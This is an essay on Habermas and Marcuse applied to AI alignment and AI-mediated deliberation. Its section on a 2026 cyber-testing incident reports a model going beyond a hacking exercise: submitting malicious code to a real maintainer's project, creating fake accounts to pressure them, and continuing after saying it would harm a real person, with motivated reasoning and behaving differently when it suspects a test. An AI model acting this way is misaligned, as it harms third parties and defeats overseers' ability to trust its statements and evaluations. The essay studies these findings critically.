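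Someone who thought of an AI system as an optimiser with a separable goal would have predicted that it would write worse code but otherwise behave the same. Habermas did not have to think of it this way, because he distinguished two kinds of standard, and standards can differ even if one mechanism in the machine serves both. But a designer who used his division between work and interaction as a plan for building a machine would have been wrong about how it would behave. Marcuse would have been less surprised, since he thought that the way people do their jobs carries over into the rest of their lives.

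The computer-security class experiment supports Habermas, though. The code was the same in both experiments, but the assistant deceived the person who had asked for help in only one of them. The model therefore generalized from a breach of trust, which belongs to what Habermas calls interaction, rather than from a technique for writing unsafe code. This result doesn't support the idea that domination lies in the technique itself.

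The retrained model could still program and argue fluently, so the experiment does not show that ability and good values go together either. The model's values seem to have been connected to one another, so that a lapse in one area led to lapses in others, and a model's good habits may well be connected in the same way.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it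 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated responses in place of the internet. On a long task, a model has to condense its earlier work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions about its situation.

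With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack or was preparing to in all 25 trials. The researchers then added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in three of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

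Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Most often, it took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that an AI was running the project, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. In 12 per cent of its responses it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less often, so lack of ability does not explain them.

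The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They had no detailed information about the training, so the evidence for this cause is indirect.

Marcuse, who had complained that people's ideals count for little in practice, would have recognised the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. The model gave the decent answer when it only had to answer a question. If the suspicion about training is correct, it further supports his argument, because the goal of finishing the task would have influenced the model's judgement of what was true.

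In Habermas's terms, the moral question of whether to trick a stranger is a practical one. He would have noticed that the model often considered only a technical question, whether the stranger's account belonged to the exercise. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which it attacked. He could add that Mythos 5 reasoned badly even by technical standards, which require accurate observation. A more careful observer would have realised that the maintainer was real, but the trials with 16 clarifications suggest that realising this would not have been enough to stop the attack.

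The incident also shows a danger in changing what counts as good reasoning. If training can bias a model's view of the facts towards finishing a task, it can presumably bias it towards kindness too. A medical assistant would be dangerous if it expected every patient to recover because the thought was comforting. A model's values can guide its response to the facts, but they should not alter its view of them. The home-care system meets this standard because it rejects the cruel rota without denying that the rota saves hours. This danger makes Marcuse's suggestion that scientists in a free society would establish different facts look riskier.

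Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

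Anthropic's newer models showed an improvement, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from this suspicion or from a corrected disposition. A compassionate agent, in Gabriel and Ghazavi's sense, would behave well whether or not it thought anyone was checking. A carefully argued constitution does not guarantee such an agent either, since Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, five months after Anthropic published its constitution.

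### Is a talking machine doing work or taking part in interaction?

Habermas's division between work and interaction has no obvious place for a machine that talks. One answer is that the machine is only doing work. On this view, its developers aim at a result, test the model and correct it, and the model produces whatever words its training has made likely to succeed. In Gehlen's sequence, it would just take over another human function.

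*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) supports this answer. It applies Habermas's theory to language models and finds that they "adapt strategically" when their surroundings suggest that an institution is evaluating them, and do not sustain communicative action. Habermas called action strategic when it aims to influence other people in order to succeed, instead of trying to reach an understanding with them. A change in how a model writes under observation is rather weak evidence of strategic action, since a witness picks her words more carefully in court than in a pub but may be trying to be understood in both places.

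*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a better case, although it relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann rather than on Habermas. In Luhmann's theory, the receiver completes a communication by interpreting it, so people can communicate successfully with a machine whatever is going on inside it. *Asymmetric Communication* therefore separates competence in communicating from being an agent that can know things and answer for them. It describes a model's false statements as fluent text with no entitlement to be believed, and it looks to the people who deploy the system for accountability. If the home-care office receives a false report from a model that a resident has moved away, the office can reproach only the supplier or itself.

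The other answer starts from how language models acquire their abilities. They learn from letters, quarrels, court judgments and apologies, in which people make claims and answer objections. Unlike a crane, a model can give a reason when asked and withdraw a statement when shown that it is false. Habermas defined interaction by shared norms and argument, and his definition does not mention a human body. Anthropic's constitution also fits this answer best, since there would be little point in addressing arguments to something that arguments could not influence.

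Habermas's account of speech suggests how to test the two answers. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he held that someone who says something seriously claims that it is true, that she is entitled to say it and that she means it. Listeners can dispute the first two claims by argument, but to judge the third they have to see whether she acts accordingly. Mythos 5 did badly on this last test, because it wrote that an attack would harm a real person and went on attacking. The answers and the attacks mostly came from separate runs that started from the same summary, so the mismatch was not quite like a person breaking her word, but it does make the answers a poor guide to the model's conduct.

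The 16 clarifications gave the model reasons not to attack but never stopped it, whereas the explicit prohibition usually did. Here the model responded much more to something like an order than to reasons, which in Habermas's terms is closer to obeying power than to reaching an understanding. The evidence is limited to one model in one situation, and the prohibition may have worked partly because it stated the limits of the task more clearly.

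People also act against what they say, but others still treat them as partners in interaction. They object, and the offender may see their point and change her behaviour. When a model misbehaves, its developers adjust it until the behaviour stops. This is work in Habermas's sense, even if they use a document full of reasons to do it. A user can persuade a model of something during a conversation, but unless the model keeps some record, the next user has to start again. The model's part in the conversation would more plausibly count as interaction if good arguments, but not bad ones, could lastingly change its conduct.

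*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* asks whether engineers could build "Habermasian moderators", systems that keep a discussion equal and centred on argument whether or not anyone is observing them. Habermas objected in 2025 to lending his name to an AI mediator, so he would probably have disliked the phrase. But a moderator does not have to be a full partner in the discussion. At a town meeting, a system could divide speaking time and summarise each side's case fairly while the residents argued and made the decision.

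## Who decides which ends are built in

The residents at such a meeting might discuss what their home-care system should aim for and still disagree. In a July 1977 conversation, published in English as *Theory and Politics* (1978), Marcuse and Habermas argued about where to look for a way to decide such questions. Marcuse based reason on human drives, while Habermas based it on language, specifically on the conditions under which people can agree without coercion.

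### Reason in the drives or in language

Marcuse began from two value judgements: that living is better than not living, and that a good life is better than a bad one. In the exchanges that Iijima quotes, he called these judgements irreducible. He traced them to Eros, Freud's name for the drives that preserve life and bind people together. He also used them to judge restrictions on people's freedom, counting a restriction as rational if it demonstrably improves people's chances of a better life in a better society.

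Habermas was willing to use the word Eros, but he objected that people stop agreeing about a better life once they have to interpret what that means. A daughter might want her frail father to move into a care home for his safety, while he wants to stay in the house where he has lived for forty years, despite the risk of falling on the stairs. Both prefer a good life to a bad one, but no drive determines how much independence he should give up for safety.

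The example also shows a weakness in Marcuse's test, which depends on the word "demonstrably". A doctor may be able to demonstrate that people fall less often in care homes, but she cannot demonstrate that the father's life will be better there unless he is one of the people she has to convince.

Habermas suspected that Marcuse's view of reason had an unwelcome political consequence. In *Eros and Civilization* (1955), Marcuse asked who is entitled to set standards for people whose minds have adapted to a lack of freedom. From Plato to Rousseau, he wrote, the only honest answer was an "educational dictatorship" of those who supposedly know the real good. Iijima explains that if reason is a drive everyone has, those who first understand what it requires can impose it on the rest. They can even deny that this is coercion by claiming that the others would give themselves the same orders if they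 understood their own nature.

Marcuse answered that he had worded the passage to provoke, and that dictatorship was not the main issue. He conceded nothing on the main issue. He did want to base reason on human nature, and he thought it necessary.

Habermas quoted Marcuse slightly unfairly, because Marcuse calls the old answer obsolete in the next sentence. He argued that an elite no longer had a monopoly on knowing how to give everyone a humane existence. But this is knowledge of means, and a society in which everybody knows how to run a care home still has to decide whether the father should live in one.

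Marcuse faced the same difficulty over needs. In *One-Dimensional Man* he defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on people in order to repress them. He said that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to give their own answer. This rules out dictatorship in the long run but leaves open who decides in the meantime, which matters because Marcuse (1967) also held that liberation involves "the transformation of needs". Suppose a developer trained the home-care system to serve the needs that residents would have in a free society. The developer would have to decide what those needs were, and could dismiss any complaint as a sign that the residents were not yet free.

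People can still be mistaken about what they need, and Marcuse's distinction is useful as an objection that anyone can raise against anyone else. A neighbour can tell the father that he dreads care homes only because of a television drama, and he can consider whether she is right. Used this way, though, the distinction is part of the kind of argument Habermas had in mind.

Marcuse came back to the question in 1979. He had planned to visit Habermas in Starnberg but suffered a stroke, and Habermas saw him in intensive care in a Frankfurt hospital. Marcuse told him he now knew that our most basic value judgements rest on compassion, on our sensitivity to the suffering of others. Habermas repeated the remark at a memorial meeting the following March and called the visit their last philosophical encounter.

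Compassion is a better candidate than Eros in one respect, because it directs attention to someone else. But Habermas's 1977 objection still applies. The daughter wants her father in a care home out of compassion, and a friend who helps him stay at home may also be acting out of compassion. Both see that his suffering matters, but they still have to work out what would relieve it.

### When agreement fails and when people are absent

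Habermas thought that people who argue freely must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that in a late article Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and treated every political decision as fallible. People who still disagree when time runs out can therefore vote, provided that the losing side can keep arguing and reopen the matter.

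This works for decisions that people can reverse. A town can retrain its home-care system next year if the losing side persuades enough residents. If the town sells its only care home to a developer of luxury flats, the losing side may persuade enough residents later but be unable to get the home back.

A decision can also affect people and animals that cannot argue at all. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, recalls Habermas's view that when an animal takes part in our dealings, we meet it as another being in need of protection. We then take on a "fiduciary responsibility" for its claims, like a trustee looking after a child's inheritance. Habermas limited this to the animals that people actually deal with, so a farmer owes something to her cow, but it is much less clear what anybody owes to a whale.

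A trustee also has to find out what to argue for. The farmer notices that the cow limps and flinches when she touches its leg. Without some sensitivity to suffering, she might see only a slower cow. Marcuse's last remark supplies something Habermas's theory needs. Compassion can alert people to a stake nobody has put into words, and they can then argue about what to do. But people often feel more for one child they have seen than for thousands they have not, so arguments about fairness have to correct compassion.

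### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, their name for an AI system that drafted agreements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the system with 5,734 participants in Britain, who worked in groups of up to five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

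Each member privately wrote a short opinion. A language model turned the opinions into several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predictions as votes and returned the leading statements. The members ranked those themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised statements, which the members also ranked. A round took about 15 minutes.

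The rule for counting votes is a choice about fairness. In an invented example, five residents rate their agreement, out of ten, with each of three statements about closing their high street to cars.

| Statement | Ann, Bob and Cem | Dee | Eva | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close it every day | 8 each | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Close it at weekends | 7 each | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Close it for a trial month | 5 each | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

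A rule that maximises average agreement selects the weekend closure. A rule that maximises the agreement of the least satisfied person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, selects the trial month. If the residents vote on the statements two at a time, daily closure beats each of the others by three votes to two. Any of the three results could be described to the residents as their common ground.

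The DeepMind team tried average and least-satisfied rules in a 2022 system, then chose a ranked vote for its successor, the Habermas Machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper about the Habermas Machine, explains that people can distort an average by exaggerating. If Ann, Bob and Cem each claimed that their agreement with the weekend closure was only 4, its average would fall to 4.8 and their favourite would win. A ranked vote removes this temptation because it ignores how strongly people say they feel, but that means it also ignores how much Dee minds.

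Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred them at just over 56 per cent, a modest lead given that 50 per cent would mean no preference. The difference in speed was larger, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected minority views in proportion to the minority's size, and the revised ones gave those views somewhat more weight. The team found similar results in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

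In Habermas's terms, the machine was doing "work". The paper's summary, reprinted by The Living Library, gives the machine's goal as "maximizing group approval ratings", and the researchers trained it to do this better. That alone is not an objection to the machine, since a microphone is also a piece of technique and can help people hear each other. The machine would replace Habermas's ideal only if it took over something that people have to do themselves.

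Palomo Hernández argues that it did. The members never spoke to each other. They took part at four points, twice to write and twice to rank, and nobody had to answer anybody else's reasons. Their views did converge, but a member who moved towards the group may have found a good argument in the draft or may only have learned that she was outnumbered. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that keeping people apart reduces the pressure to say what sounds acceptable. The arrangement therefore protects a shy resident from a domineering neighbour, but it also prevents her from hearing anything useful he might have told her, such as a fact about the bus timetable.

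The designers deliberately focused on combining opinions fairly and did not address the quality of the opinions. If all five residents wrongly believed that the law forbade weekend closures, the machine could write a clear statement that repeated the mistake, and they might all approve it. For Habermas, approval matters because people have tested each other's claims, so this agreement would be worth much less than it seemed.

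In 2025, Alessandro Volpe also questioned what kind of agreement such a machine produces. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the argument, Habermas never said that people should steer a discussion towards consensus as its goal. Palomo Hernández rightly adds that the machine could not finish without a winning statement, although that statement could presumably record that the group was split. He is less convincing when he calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, because the term fits the averaging rule of 2022 better than the ranked vote. He also complains that a language model generated the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers, but he grants that a group could use the tool on its own questions.

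Much depends, then, on what people do with the draft. If the residents read it aloud, quarrel over it and can throw it away, it is roughly like a draft from a good clerk. If the council adopts it because a model predicts that they would approve, the council has substituted a forecast for their consent. As a safeguard for AI contributions to public debate, Monti sensibly suggests that people disclose where the text came from and that somebody be ready to defend its claims.

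By 2026 the main question had become how to include more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes a way to include 1,000 residents, seated at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then one for each group of ten tables, and finally one for all ten groups together. Anyone could inspect all 111 statements. The paper warns that a single statement optimised for a very large group could turn out short and bland, and repeated merging may have the same effect.

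*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf, because participants in such systems must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This saves residents time, but it leaves out deliberation in Habermas's sense. When a resident's representative changes its position, she does not see a reason that she could accept or reject unless she reads the exchange.

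People have reached such decisions without AI mediation, but slowly. In the early 2000s, Americans began to debate the rules for who receives a donated kidney. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, patients, doctors and others gave their views over many rounds, and the resulting algorithm weighs ten variables. Patient groups and doctors praised it, but the process took twenty years, and some people on the waiting list must have died before it ended.

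### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A year before the Habermas Machine, Anthropic tried to let the public choose the written principles it used to train a model. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's summary of the work, admitted that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI systems and that the public had little opportunity to influence them.

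The two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. They did this on Polis, an online platform that groups voters with similar opinions. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers then selected statements, grouped them by hand, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result.

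Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on principles drawn from public input with one trained on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles performed equally well on ordinary tasks and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. This is evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public had asked. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

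*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process was a kind of majority rule. Polis offers some protection against this, because it can multiply the rates of agreement in different opinion groups instead of counting supporters. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller support a rule, it has 690 supporters but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A rule that 60 per cent of each group supports has 600 supporters but scores 0.36. Multiplying therefore favours the rule with substantial support in both groups, but it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to show up as a group, such as people with a rare disability.

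Some participants wanted the model to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support, so the researchers left both out. But the model would still have to respond to questions such as whether the state should force people to accept a vaccine. Its answers would depend on its other principles and its earlier training, which the public had not chosen. Agreement ended when people had to interpret what they shared, the point Habermas had identified in 1977. The developers' choices then took the place of agreement, and no one had to defend them.

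Polis does not let participants reply to each other either, so the exercise was more like an elaborate poll than a debate. Anthropic later used one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, in the constitution for its 2024 Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution of January 2026 had an Anthropic employee as its main author. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* does give one reason to prefer any written constitution to ratings by hired workers, which is that outsiders can read and debate the principles. They can do this whoever wrote the text, but only the company can change it.

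### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

Both experiments assumed that developers should ask people which values they want, instead of working out which values are correct. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, defends this approach in general terms in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He observes that people hold competing moral beliefs, and he wants to prevent some from simply imposing theirs on the rest. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not get everyone to recognise it. He concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection while still disagreeing about morality.

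Gabriel also explains why developers cannot avoid the choice by letting a system learn from human behaviour. They would still have to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fanatics. If the system learned from a moral expert, somebody would have to pick the expert. People may also be wrong, so what they do or believe does not settle what they ought to do.

He considers three ways of finding fair principles. Developers could look for an overlap between moral traditions, as supporters of human rights have done. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the carer or the person in bed would probably want decent treatment for both. Or they could combine people's actual views by voting, which is closest to what the two experiments did.

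None of these is quite what Habermas wanted. He thought a moral norm is valid only if the same reasons can convince everyone, and he regarded an agreement that each side accepts for its own reasons as a compromise. A Catholic and an atheist might both want a home-care system never to deceive a patient, one because lying is a sin and the other because patients have a right to decide for themselves. Habermas would want them to keep talking. A developer who has to release the system next month could reasonably settle for the compromise, especially since the Catholic and the atheist may disagree only about unusual cases.

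Marcuse would have distrusted all three for another reason. The people who endorse a principle have grown up in the existing society, and they may endorse it only because that society taught them to. Gabriel asks for endorsement on reflection, which gives people a chance to notice this but doesn't guarantee they will. Yet anyone who overruled them would need a better claim to know their real needs, and Marcuse never explained how to recognise such a person.

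Even fairly chosen principles could fail to govern what the machine does. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load any values they like. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits moral theories on which people should produce as much good as possible. Rights are harder to fit in, because a person's right can hold even when breaking it would benefit everyone else. If the residents voted that the system must never lock anybody in, and engineers trained this as a large penalty, a big enough saving might still outweigh it. Since Gabriel wrote, developers have trained models on written principles, which can at least state a right directly instead of as a penalty. *C3AI* found that it is still an open question whether the model then respects the right.

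### Whether one may design a person

So far the question has been who chooses for the people an AI system will affect. Habermas raised a different question, about the being that is designed. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) he argued that parents should not choose their children's genetic traits, for example to give a daughter musical talent.

Parents also shape children by bringing them up, so Habermas had to explain why choosing their genes is different. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano can argue with them, stop at fifteen and decide at thirty that they were wrong. If they chose her genes, she can still argue, but she cannot revise what they did. They decided alone, for their own reasons, before she could object. She may then find it harder to regard herself as the sole author of her life. She can also never change places with her parents in this respect, as people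 who deal with each other as equals can in principle. Habermas wrote, in a line that Monti quotes, that until now "only persons born, not persons made" had taken part in social interaction. He made an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree.

Critics can reply that nobody chooses their own genes anyway, and that a gift for music does not oblige anyone to play. Habermas answers that parents, unlike nature, have intentions. This seems more persuasive as a point about the daughter's relationship with her parents than about her freedom, since she may be able to do just as much with chosen genes as with unchosen ones.

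For the argument to apply to an AI system, four things would have to be true of it:

1. It has a life of its own, which it could regard as its own doing or as somebody else's.
2. It is capable of taking part in argument as an equal, answering for what it says and does.
3. Its makers fix its character for purposes that they could not presume it would accept.
4. It cannot later examine that character and change it for reasons of its own.

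Monti gives grounds for denying the first two. In his account, language models make original contributions to a discussion but share no world of experience with other speakers, and their claims derive from the texts developers trained them on. He also wrote that models do nothing but write, so nobody can check their sincerity against their other actions. That reason is out of date, because models now carry out long tasks. But being able to act does not give a system a life that design could spoil, and there is no agreed way to find out whether a system has such a life.

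The third condition sometimes holds, since companies train models partly to sell them. The fourth is a peculiar case because an AI system's character is much easier to change than a person's genes, but its developers are the ones who can change it. A model may raise objections in a conversation, and its developers may even ask for them, but this doesn't give it any power over its next round of training.

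If all four conditions did hold, developers would find Habermas's conclusion hard to carry out. He could advise parents to leave their children's genes alone, but developers can't do the same with a model's character, because an untrained model would have none and even careless training would give it one. They would have to stop making such systems, limit themselves to traits the system could be presumed to want, or give it a real say in revising its traits. Giving it that say would conflict with a common aim of alignment, which is to keep a system from changing its values in ways its makers did not intend.

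An AI system might also meet only part of the first condition, if it could suffer but could not answer for itself in argument. Habermas's objection to designing a person would then not apply, but what he said about animals might, and people who dealt with the system would have to act as its trustees. They would face a harder version of the farmer's problem, because a language model can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. A cow's limp is good evidence of pain because the cow did not learn it from human writing.
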